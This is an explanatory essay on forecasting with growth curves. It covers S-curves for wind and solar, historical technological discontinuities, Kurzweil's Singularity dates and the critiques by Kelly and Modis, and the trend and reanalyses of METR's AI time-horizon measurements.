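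The choice of curve greatly affected forecasts of wind and solar power. In *Probabilistic projections of global wind and solar power growth*, Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues (2026) fitted several models to data up to 2015 and compared the models' forecasts of wind and solar's share of world electricity in 2023.

| Forecast for 2023 | Onshore wind | Solar |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential curve | 13% | 12% |
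| Logistic curve | 5% | 1.5% |
| Their own model | 7.8% | 4.8% |
| Actual share | 7% | 5.3% |

The exponential forecast for solar was more than twice the actual share, and the logistic forecast was less than a third of it. Their own model did better by using countries that had adopted wind and solar early as a guide to the rest. They simulated 13,000 imaginary worlds of 150 countries each and trained a machine-learning model to infer global growth from early national growth. (They designed it after 2015, of course, when they already knew that solar had boomed. But it also beat simple curves on nuclear power, gas turbines and mobile phones.)

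### Where the inflection point can be measured

Jakhmola and colleagues detect a global inflection point in onshore wind but none in solar, which is still accelerating. Many countries have passed inflection points in both technologies. In these countries, researchers can measure the peak speed of growth, which for a logistic curve is kL/4, where L is the ceiling and k the growth constant. In *National growth dynamics of wind and solar power*, Cherp, Vinichenko and colleagues (2021) found that the typical country's annual growth peaked at 0.8% of its electricity supply for onshore wind and 0.6% for solar.

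Estimates of the peak speed of growth stay fairly stable as more data come in, and they depend little on which S-curve one fits. Estimates of the ceiling are much less stable and depend on whether one fits a logistic or a Gompertz curve. *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026) compared 120 historical technologies and found that their growth is systematically asymmetric, so it isn't generally safe to assume that growth is fastest at half the ceiling, as it is on a logistic curve.

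An inflection point can also turn out to be temporary. To find one, Jakhmola and colleagues fit a logistic curve to the data up to a given year and check whether deployment has passed half the estimated ceiling. When they add later years, the estimated ceiling sometimes rises and the inflection point moves to a later date. In Greece, Australia, China and other countries, growth in wind or solar power slowed and then became faster than before, often after a policy change.

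*Rethinking S-curves for policy-driven energy technologies* (2026), from the same research group, finds that national growth typically stops accelerating at about 3% of electricity generation. A forecaster who took this for the midpoint of a logistic curve would expect a ceiling of about 6%. Onshore wind alone supplied more than that share of the world's electricity by 2023.

Experts who use S-curves still disagree widely about how much solar power will grow. Wagenvoort gives a median forecast of about 80,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2050, comparable to all the useful energy the world consumes today, with a 90% range of 13,000 to 470,000. In the median forecast by Jakhmola and colleagues, solar provides only 21% of the world's electricity in 2050, less than onshore wind. Even with decades of data and a well-defined unit, estimates of the ceiling still depend mostly on assumptions. A slowdown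 in an AI trend would be at least as hard to interpret, since it could be the midpoint of an S-curve or a pause between two periods of fast growth.

### How often technologies jump

All these curves are smooth. The research group AI Impacts studied how often real progress departs from such curves, as a guide to whether AI might improve abruptly. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) measures a discontinuity by how many years early the progress arrived. Suppose a record of 600 has been rising by 2 a year, and five years later someone reaches 800. That is 100 years of progress in five years, a discontinuity of 95 years. The researchers counted jumps of at least 10 years, called those of at least 100 years large, and called a jump robust if it clearly broke from a well-defined trend.

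They examined 38 trends and found 88 discontinuities, 39 of them large. Only 14 were both large and robust, and they came from ten events:

| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| The ship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
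| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying weapons across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge spans | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying weapons across the Atlantic | About 500 |
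| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

The causes vary. Nuclear weapons drew on a newly discovered source of energy and an enormous research budget. The Paris Gun may have been feasible for some time before the German army wanted a weapon to frighten Parisians. The most instructive cases involve a threshold. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) explains that aeroplanes got steadily faster after 1903, but their speed didn't count towards the transatlantic record until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. The first nonstop crossing, in 1919, therefore added sixteen years of improvement to the record at once. Anyone who had tracked the range and speed of aeroplanes separately could have predicted this jump. AI could jump in usefulness in the same way if one missing ability limited the use of several others that were improving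 smoothly.

Whether a jump counts as a discontinuity can depend on the curve it is compared with. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size. But the size of Royal Navy warships had been growing more like a hyperbola that would reach infinity in the late 1860s, and on that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. The hyperbolic forecast failed, as the 1960 population forecast did. By many measures, nobody built a ship larger than the *Great Eastern* for about forty years.

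Jumps often came with a lasting change in growth rate. Grace counts 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of them a change coincided with a discontinuity. She says this quick observation needs checking, but it suggests that a jump is a reason to expect further fast progress.

About a third of the 38 trends had a large, robust discontinuity. That share is an upper bound for technology in general, since AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain one. *A prior for technological discontinuities* estimates that about four technologies in a separate sample of 50 would qualify, which its author thinks may still be too many.

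Two of the 38 trends were about AI, and neither jumped ahead by ten years' worth of progress. Chess programs improved so smoothly from 1984 to 2018 that a point four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, was only a few years ahead of its trend, though that trend was based on just two years of earlier data.

Measuring jumps in years also makes them harder to find in fast-moving fields. If a quantity doubles every four months, ten years of progress is 30 doublings, or a billionfold increase. A sudden eightfold improvement would equal only one year of progress, far too little for AI Impacts to count as a jump, even if it carried AI past an important milestone.

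## Kurzweil's Singularity and the knee of the exponential curve

The best-known date for a technological singularity, 2045, comes from extending a cost trend much like those of solar panels and transistors. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Ray Kurzweil (2005) describes the Singularity as a future period when technological change will be so fast, and its effects so deep, that it irreversibly transforms human life. He accepts that the growth rates behind it stay finite and that the curve has no break, so his critics asked why any one point on it would be special.

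### The calculation behind 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil argues that technology improves exponentially because each generation of tools helps build the next. He calls this the law of accelerating returns. In 2005, he estimated that the price-performance of computing, the number of calculations per second that a dollar buys, was doubling about once a year. He thought the doubling time was shrinking, because a cheaper technology attracts more research money. This "double" exponential growth is faster than exponential, but it stays finite at every date.

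To get a date from the trend, Kurzweil estimated how much computing power a machine would need to do what a human brain does. Using four methods, he arrived at a range of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ calculations per second, and he used the top of that range to be cautious. In a Q&A about the book, he expected supercomputers to reach that level around 2010 and a $1,000 computer to reach it by 2020. He expected the software to take longer. Researchers would learn it largely by reverse-engineering the brain, and would have good models of all its regions by the mid-2020s. With both hardware and software in place, he expected a computer to pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that a judge in conversation with it could not tell it from a person.

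Kurzweil predicts the Singularity for 2045. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the calculation behind this date. The calculation compares the computing power the world produces in one year with that of all living human brains, about 10²⁶ calculations per second.

| | Early 2030s | Mid-2040s |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations per second for $1,000 | 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ |
| Yearly spending on computing | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
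| Calculations per second produced in a year | 10²⁶ | 10³⁵ |
| Compared with all human brains | About equal | A billion times as much |

Kurzweil doesn't count the early 2030s as the Singularity, because he thinks human intelligence will not yet have expanded profoundly enough. AI Impacts finds it unclear why exceeding all human brains a billion times over would transform the world but matching them would not. A factor of a billion might make sense as an upper bound, by which point something disruptive should already have happened.

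The date also depends on the shape of the curve. Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ takes 30 doublings, and Kurzweil allows about 13 years for them, so the doubling time has to average about five months. At one doubling a year, the same threshold would come around 2062. (Elsewhere he expects $1,000 to buy the power of a thousand brains by 2030, which is 10¹⁹. Annual doubling from there reaches the threshold in 2053.)

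Kurzweil's hardware forecasts have a mixed record. The Japanese K computer reached 10¹⁶ calculations per second in 2011, close to the date he predicted. But in 2020, Nvidia's $699 RTX 3080 graphics card performed about 3 × 10¹³ calculations per second at standard precision, so $1,000 bought less than a two-hundredth of the computing power he had forecast. That was still within a factor of three of his lowest estimate for the brain.

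Kurzweil has kept both dates. In an interview about the book's sequel, he told Science Friday that he was sticking with 2045 and that the 2029 milestone would probably come early. TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction* quotes him as doubting that anyone would be convinced by 2026. In September 2026, the Hungarian news report *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*, from itmania.hu, described him as still holding to his old forecast.

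Kurzweil has somewhat changed what he predicts for each date. He now expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with the full range of human abilities, in 2029, whereas in the book he predicted that a machine would pass the Turing test by then. For 2045, PC Gamer reports that he predicts a millionfold expansion of intelligence in people who have merged with machines. The book's figure was a billionfold, but it compared a year's new computers with all human brains.

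Kurzweil's account of the trend has changed too. In 2012 he still called it better than exponential, but in the Science Friday interview he described an absolutely straight line on a logarithmic graph, with the same proportional gain every year for 81 years. A straight line on that graph means a constant doubling time, but the book's calculation for 2045 depends on a shrinking doubling time.

### Why an exponential has no knee

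Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that technology was beginning to reach the "knee of the curve", after which growth turns explosive. He illustrated this with an exponential curve on a linear chart, with the knee labeled. In September of that year, an early reader objected that exponential curves don't have knees. The apparent knee moves when the chart's scale changes, and it always appears near the right-hand edge, so it always seems to have just happened.

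A little calculus confirms this. The natural meaning of "knee" is the point where the drawn curve bends most sharply. Let X and Y be distances on the paper, in centimetres across and up. An exponential is then Y = Ae^(cX). Its slope is s = cY, its second derivative is cs, and its curvature is

κ = Y″ / (1 + Y′²)^(3/2) = cs / (1 + s²)^(3/2)

Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives 1 + s² = 3s², so the curvature is greatest where s = 1/√2, a slope of about 0.71, or 35 degrees. The curve has that slope at a height of 1/(c√2), which is 1.02 times the width of one doubling time on the paper.

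The width of the chart determines how high on the page the knee, the curve's sharpest bend, appears. Compressing the vertical axis so that each centimetre represents ten times as much leaves the knee at the same height on the page, but that height now represents a quantity ten times as large, which the curve reaches about 3.3 doubling times later. If the quantity doubles every year, a knee in 2005 moves to 2008, even though the data have not changed.

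The table shows what happens when a quantity doubles every year and the chart is always square, with the latest value at the top.

| Years on the chart | Knee appears at year | Years before the right-hand edge |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 15.7 | 4.3 |
| 40 | 34.7 | 5.3 |

Each time someone updates a linear-scale chart of exponential growth with another year, growth appears to have taken off a few years earlier. On a logarithmic axis, the exponential is a straight line with no knee. Kurzweil's double exponential curves upward on a logarithmic axis, but it has the shape of an ordinary exponential there, so the position of its knee also depends on the scale.

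Kurzweil's text suggests a more defensible meaning. He defines the knee as the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable, and illustrates it with a lake owner who goes on holiday when lily pads cover less than 1% of the water. Seven doublings later, they cover all of it and his fish are dead. The owner's deadline came from the size of the lake rather than from the exponential curve itself.

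### Kelly's objection and Kurzweil's reply

Technology writer Kevin Kelly extended the objection from the knee to the Singularity itself in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an early 2006 essay in The Technium. If the Singularity is the nearly vertical part of an exponential on a linear chart, then the curve is nearly vertical at whatever date the chart ends. Philip Winston illustrated this with plots that Kelly later added to the essay. The first shows a curve that looks vertical 30 years ahead. When the chart is extended by ten years, that part looks almost flat, and the curve looks vertical near the new end date instead.

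Kelly also criticized the book's "Countdown to Singularity" chart. It plots the time between each major event and the next, from the origin of life to the personal computer, against how long ago the event happened. Both axes are logarithmic, and the points lie roughly on a straight line. The journalist Kevin Drum extended the line towards the present and found that it put the Singularity at about the time he was writing. Kelly argued that Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the same chart in 1800 and concluded that the Singularity was due that year.

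The trouble comes from measuring time backwards from the present. If each gap is a fixed fraction of the time between the event and the present, then the rate of events is proportional to 1/(tₛ − t), where tₛ is the date of the chart. Kelly calls this growth exponential, but it is hyperbolic, and its singularity falls at the present because that is where the time axis starts. Whether Franklin's points would also have formed a straight line depends on which events people of his time thought important.

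In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (May 2006), Kurzweil conceded that an exponential looks the same everywhere and that the Singularity "is not a discrete event". He called Drum's extension of the chart invalid, partly for the reasons Kelly gave, and said the chart shows only that change has accelerated. Forecasting from a trend requires putting time on a linear axis and checking that the technology can sustain the growth.

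He then argued that the Singularity should be compared to the event horizon of a black hole, not to infinity. Nothing that crosses the event horizon can return. Densities there are not infinite, but an outside observer can't easily see past it. Similarly, he thinks people can reason about life after the Singularity but will find it hard to picture.

Kurzweil's book compares the Singularity to both a mathematical singularity and a black hole's event horizon. It explains the word with a graph of 1/x going to infinity, and describes a phase in which technology appears to expand at infinite speed. Kurzweil's reply drops the mathematical metaphor, and with it the idea that the curve's steepness identifies the date. The event horizon metaphor doesn't provide a date either, because the limit of what people can foresee moves as they learn more, whereas a black hole's mass fixes where its horizon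 lies. Kelly's description of the Singularity as a travelling mirage fits this moving limit rather well.

Kurzweil's best argument uses the growth of the early internet. When its predecessor, the Arpanet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 20,000, 40,000 and then 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later the network grew from 10 million nodes to 80 million, which looks identical on a logarithmic chart but changed the lives of ordinary people.

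This answers Kelly's claim that every point on an exponential is equally a singularity. Equal doublings can have very different consequences if the world responds to a quantity's level as well as its growth rate. But the argument supports a threshold, which needs evidence from outside the curve, such as the number of users at which a network becomes useful to a shopkeeper. For 2045, Kurzweil offers only the billionfold comparison as evidence.

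Kelly also objected that a mind might be intelligent enough to imagine a greater intelligence but unable to build one. He thinks this is true of chimpanzees, and nobody knows whether it is true of humans. Kurzweil replied that researchers were already simulating parts of the brain, and that its design must be fairly simple because the genome holds only 30 to 100 million bytes of compressed information. The genome's size limits the length of the initial instructions, but to develop, a child's brain also needs years of experience that the genome does not contain.

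Kelly also claimed that nobody inside such a transition can perceive it. However, Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, reports that the founders of the payments company Stripe told investors in August that the world had entered the singularity on 1 January 2026. Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Jack Clark have also said that it has begun. Clark defines it as scientific progress too fast for humans to keep up with, which is close to one of Kurzweil's definitions. By that definition, the Singularity could arrive well before 2045, even though the hardware threshold is still far away. Kelly reposted his essay after 20 years with a note that the singularity is an ongoing illusion.

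### Modis's ceiling and the next S-curve

Theodore Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, questions the historical data behind Kurzweil's forecast. Kurzweil had used data that Modis, a physicist, collected on major events in the history of the universe. Kurzweil writes that 15 lists of such events show the same smooth acceleration, but Modis says that only 12 were independent. Modis had added the dates to one list himself, and another consisted of his own guesses. He also wonders whether there is any acceleration, since people remember recent events better and rate them as more important. For example, someone had told him that Facebook mattered as much as the internet.

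Modis took the data at face value and fitted the amount of change per milestone with both an exponential and the bell-shaped growth rate of a logistic. The exponential fit predicted the next milestones in 2009, 2015 and 2018, then one every six days by 2022 and infinite change within a year after that. The logistic fit predicted the next two in 2033 and 2078. The exponential forecast has clearly failed, and the logistic one also looks doubtful unless one thinks that the AI of the 2020s matters less than the internet did.

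Modis's main objection is that exponentials in nature turn out to be the early part of S-curves. He agrees that an exponential has no knee, but asks where Kurzweil's would fall if it meant the point when growth starts to seriously affect society. When a logistic reaches 13% of its ceiling, the matching exponential is already 15% higher, and Modis thinks nobody could still confuse the two. The knee must therefore come earlier, with at least a sevenfold increase left. To limit how early it can come, he argues that a process with less than a tenth of its growth behind it can't have serious effects, just as a tree seedling can still be eaten by rabbits. In his examples of American oil, world population and transistors per chip, he puts the knee at 7% to 13% of the ceiling. That leaves growth of between 7 and 14 times, or roughly tenfold, which he considers far too little for a Singularity.

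The seedling comparison is the weak part of Modis's argument, because a technology can matter long before it reaches a tenth of its ceiling. Computers were breaking military codes in the 1940s, when their power was a minute fraction of today's. Modis also needs to know the ceiling to say what fraction of it the knee represents, and the ceiling can rarely be estimated from early data. For example, his own population fit levels off below 10 billion people if it starts in 1900, but at 1.75 trillion if it starts in the year 0.

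His forecasts for computing were too low, though he was right to expect a slowdown in chips. He allowed at most an eightfold increase in transistors per processor, and made his curve level off by the late 2020s. Nvidia's largest graphics processor went from 7.1 billion transistors in 2012 to 80 billion in 2022, an elevenfold increase. But that is one doubling every 2.9 years, slower than the two years of Moore's law. He also expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to level off at 33% of the population within ten years. By 2022, about two-thirds of the world was online. (One of his S-curves did better. Fitted to AIDS deaths as a share of all American deaths up to 1988, it implied that growth would be almost over by 1994, and growth had essentially stopped by 1995. Deaths then declined as medication improved.)

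Kurzweil answered the S-curve objection before Modis made it. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, he describes the history of computing as a cascade of S-curves, one for each way of building a computer: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, discrete transistors and integrated circuits. As each approached its limit, the pressure to find another grew. Engineers shrank vacuum tubes until they could no longer maintain the vacuum, then switched to transistors. He expected three-dimensional chips to come next.

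A sum of S-curves can approximate an exponential as long as new ones keep starting. If they start at regular intervals, each with ten times the ceiling of the last, the total rises tenfold per interval, with small ripples on a logarithmic axis. Computing as a whole could then exceed Modis's tenfold limit even if each technology stayed within it, since five successive tenfold gains make a 100,000-fold gain.

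Modis replies that the cascade itself has a ceiling. The stable chemical elements were discovered in four waves over three centuries, and together the waves trace one large S-curve. He adds that the smaller curves get shorter as the large one nears its ceiling. He estimates that if the names on a computer maker's boxes start to change three times as often, the technology is about 87% exhausted. Kurzweil, by contrast, treats a similar pattern, the shortening intervals between new approaches, as evidence of acceleration.

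In a response printed with Modis's chapter, Kurzweil accepts that there is an ultimate ceiling but estimates, from the matter and energy that computation requires, that it is trillions of times above the present level. But that is a limit on what is possible, and engineers may stop far short of it. The cascade also includes only four changes of technology in the past century, which is little evidence that the next will come on time.

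Kurzweil's other point in that response, that hardware is only one source of progress, has held up better. He cites a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 in that 43-million-fold improvement, and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000. A ceiling on transistors per chip would therefore not have stopped progress on that problem.

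In 2012, Modis expected the pace of change to decline soon, and the baby boomers to see more change than any other generation. Progress in AI has sped up instead. In October 2026, Kahn reports, OpenAI posted 722 mathematical papers by an unreleased model, addressing more than 370 open problems. Kurzweil's 2029 forecast looks much less extravagant than it did in 2005, although he had stressed first working out how each region of the brain operates, and developers instead trained large neural networks on huge amounts of text and other data.

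## METR's time-horizon trend and the curves that fit it equally well

Kurzweil's trend measured how much computing a dollar buys, so he needed separate evidence to say what a machine with that much power could do. METR, which evaluates AI models, directly measures what they can do. Its time horizon is how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that a model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025 and up to 27 hours in November 2026. Many forecasts extend this trend, but its estimated growth rate depends on which tasks and starting year are used, and several very different curves fit the recent data equally well.

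### From test results to hours

METR described its method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The method starts with software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks that take people from a second to more than 20 hours, and whose results a program can check. METR pays experienced professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can, with the same instructions as the AI models. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times for each task, so one hour and four hours average to two. For tasks that nobody has timed or finished, it usually relies on expert estimates.

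The people METR hires start each task with no background on it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* therefore compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer, not by someone who already knows the project.

Each AI model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. This logistic curve describes how the chance of success falls with the length of the task, not how anything grows over time:

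p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives one half, so h is the 50% horizon. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, h/4^(1/β). For example, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a β of 0.6 would complete 80% of tasks that take people 1.2 hours and 20% of those that take 120 hours.

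The two hours in a two-hour horizon is how long the tasks take people. Models are usually several times faster on tasks they can do. A model's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On METR's tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, never completed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

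Finally, METR fits an exponential by plotting the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and drawing a straight line through the points. The slope of the line gives the doubling time. For models released up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola or linear growth in minutes. METR doesn't use an S-curve because it has seen no slowdown from which to estimate a ceiling.

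### How the doubling time fell from seven months to 3.6

In March 2025, METR reported that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. That August, Ryan Greenblatt estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time was about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded the task set from 170 to 228 by adding 73 tasks and removing 15. It also revised 53 tasks. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The new doubling times were shorter, except over the full period since 2019, for which METR had to reuse its old estimates for the earliest models.

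| Models released since | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Starting the fit in a later year cuts the estimated doubling time by up to half. If growth had been a single exponential, the starting year would make little difference. The shorter doubling times could mean a trend break around 2024 or a gradual acceleration.

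Changing the tasks also changed the measured growth. METR's estimate for a late-2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, rose from 289 minutes to 320. The growth between the same two models therefore rose from 34-fold to 89-fold, or from about five doublings to six and a half. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty and so produce a slightly different trend.

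Models soon outgrew this task set as well. It had no task longer than 30 hours, and in May 2026 METR warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. On 20 November, METR published results from a harder set. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours for public models.

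The 27-hour figure applies only to tasks with checkable answers. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, some of which call for judgement. For instance, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

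A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, between the 89 and 131 days in the table. Because the tasks changed again, we can't tell from this figure whether progress has slowed since January.

### What the choice of rate costs

A common milestone is a horizon of one work-month, or 167 hours. Reaching it from 27 hours takes 2.6 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, models would get there in about nine months, in late summer 2027. At the old rate of seven months per doubling, they would get there in 18 months, in late spring 2028. METR's original extrapolation gave 2030, mainly because it started from a horizon of about an hour and used the slower rate. At that rate, the best models would have had a horizon of only about seven hours by November 2026.

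The forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, had to choose a doubling time in January 2026. The longest measured horizon was then about five hours, for Opus 4.5. The table shows the horizons that three doubling times imply for the end of 2026, 13 months after Opus 4.5's release.

| Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| 7 months | 18 hours |
| 131 days | 41 hours |
| 89 days | 109 hours |

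Cotra started from the long-run rate and adjusted upward slightly because recent growth might have been faster. Her median forecast was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th of about 40. In February, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Seven weeks after making the forecast, Cotra (2026) called it much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

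She didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally, since METR's 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. She changed her mind because Opus 4.6 had solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. She no longer found it plausible that models would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks in December, ten months later.

The November result of 27 hours is much closer to Cotra's first forecast than to her second. The comparison is rough, because METR had changed the tasks, and Cotra had doubted that it could build hard enough new tasks of the old kind. But she had changed her estimate by a factor of four in response to a single new model, and the later measurements don't clearly support that change.

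Cotra also questions whether very long horizons mean much. Nobody can usefully split up an hour of debugging, but people routinely divide a year-long software project into pieces that take a few weeks each. If all long projects could be divided this way, models that reliably did 80-hour tasks could make continuous progress on projects of any size. She thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing up a six-month project well enough could itself take two months. In a note for METR, a main author on its original paper raises a related problem. METR's tasks were all self-contained at the time, but most jobs that take people months involve working with others, so the tasks don't establish what a three-year horizon would mean.

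### Four curves through the same points

METR estimates each model's time horizon separately and then fits a trend to the results. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a 2026 reanalysis, does both at once with item response theory, a statistical method used to score many school exams. Percentages aren't directly comparable when students sit different papers, so exam boards estimate an ability for each student and a difficulty for each question. In the reanalysis, the AI models are the students and METR's tasks are the questions. In its model, a task's difficulty rises on average with the logarithm of the time it takes humans, plus a random term because some one-hour tasks are much harder than others.

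New models' ability then follows one of four curves over time. Because difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time humans take, a linear rise in ability means exponential growth in time horizon. A quadratic curve in ability gives superexponential growth without a singularity. A power law can grow faster or slower than an exponential, but the fitted one grows faster. A saturating curve levels off at a ceiling.

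The four fit METR's version 1.1 data about equally well. Their scores for predicting results left out of the fit are within about six points of each other, and their probabilities are almost equally accurate. Their forecasts for the 50% horizon are far apart:

| Ability curve | One-month horizon, mean date | 95% range | 125-year horizon, mean date | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 | March 2028 – May 2029 | July 2032 | June 2031 – October 2033 |
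| Power law | January 2028 | May 2027 – January 2029 | June 2030 | December 2028 – January 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | March 2027 – October 2028 | December 2029 | July 2028 – March 2032 |
| Saturating | Almost never | – | Almost never | – |

The reanalysis includes a time horizon of 125 years as a possible threshold for the automated coder in the AI Futures Project's forecasts. Going from one month to 125 years takes 10.6 doublings, which take 46 months on the linear curve (4.3 months each) and 25 months on the quadratic curve (2.4 months each on average). The gap between the curves grows from ten months at the one-month threshold to 31 months at the 125-year threshold.

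The month in the table seems to be a calendar month of about 730 hours, not a 167-hour work-month. If the horizon reaches one calendar month in September 2028 and doubles every 4.3 months, it would have been three or four hours in late 2025, which is close to METR's measurements. With a work-month, it would have been less than one hour. The choice of definition shifts the forecast date by about nine months, nearly as much as the choice of curve.

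The November results don't settle which curve is right. A horizon of 27 hours that doubles every 3.6 months would reach 730 hours around April 2028, and that date is within the 95% range of all three curves that reach 730 hours.

The reanalysis also tried a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date, like the population equation of 1960. Fitting it required assuming a rough range for that date, and the data hardly changed that range. Even if this were the right kind of curve, METR's measurements would therefore give almost no information about when a singularity would come. They also do little to rule out a ceiling, and Ge and colleagues argue from an S-curve fit that growth has already passed its inflection point.

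METR staff replied that their data go back to GPT-2 in 2019, and that most of the four curves probably wouldn't fit the earlier years well. They guessed that the linear curve and a slightly faster power law would fit the whole period best. The author then refitted all four curves to the full data. The scores were even closer together, within about three points, so the longer record didn't favour the linear curve as METR staff had expected. But the older models put a visible kink in the trend, which is hard to fit with any single smooth curve. Two straight lines might fit better, but the reanalysis didn't test them.

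### The dispute over 80% success

According to the reanalysis, METR's 80% horizons were also about ten times too long. The disagreement is over whether "80% success" refers to a random task of a given length or one of typical difficulty. Suppose a model completes 98% of easy one-hour tasks and 40% of hard ones, and the two kinds are equally common. Its chance of completing a random one-hour task is 69%, but the logistic formula gives 85% for a task halfway between the two kinds in difficulty. The hard tasks lower the average more than the easy ones raise it, so the 80% horizon is shorter for a random task than for a typical one.

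The horizon for a random task is a better guide to what to delegate than the horizon for a typical task, but according to the reanalysis, METR had measured the typical-task horizon. METR's staff replied that their logistic fit uses every attempt at every task of a given length, including hard ones, so it is closer to the random-task horizon. For one recent model, apparently Opus 4.5, METR's 80% horizon was 42 minutes, while the reanalysis gave 110 minutes for a typical task and five minutes for a random one.

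The author withdrew the claim that METR measures typical tasks but doubted that its method captures random ones either. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model, also for random tasks, and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The statistician suspected that the reanalysis had treated METR's rough guesses of task length as real timings, which would make tasks of the same length look more varied than they are. The tenfold error is far from established, since one careful model gives an eighth of METR's figure and another gives double.

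The difference between typical and random tasks matters less for forecasts than its size suggests. Switching from typical to random tasks delays the milestones by 10 to 14 months on the two accelerating curves and by 20 months on the linear curve.

### How well anyone knows the human times

Every horizon depends on how long the tasks take people, but METR has timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in version 1.1 that are eight hours or longer, and it estimated the rest. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) compares tasks that several people completed and finds that about 80% of individual times are within a factor of three of the true length, and that about the same share of estimates are within a factor of four.

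Such errors inflate the horizons of the best models, because the longest recorded task times are more likely than others to be overestimates. Correcting for this might reduce those horizons by about 30%, though METR can't rule out anything from no reduction to a 60% reduction.

The logistic fit adds its own errors. METR took the results for Opus 4.6 and changed every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes to a success. This hypothetical model is strictly better than the real one, yet its 50% horizon is nine hours instead of 12. A logistic curve assigns almost no probability to failure on a very easy task, so a few such failures force the fitted curve to be shallow, and a shallow curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. Other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to a factor of two.

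The choice of tasks matters more than any of this, in METR's view, and often makes a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. When METR left out the tasks that are publicly available, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, from 12 hours to just over seven. Almost all of the difference came from a handful of optimisation tasks that the model was very good at. (Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them.)

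The doubling time is much more reliable. If every horizon is too long by the same factor, the line on the logarithmic chart moves up but keeps its slope. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, published on 29 November, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons rose by 28% to 47% when the analysis accounted for people who had tried a task and failed, whom METR leaves out. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but at 3.6 months per doubling, that moves a milestone by only about four months.

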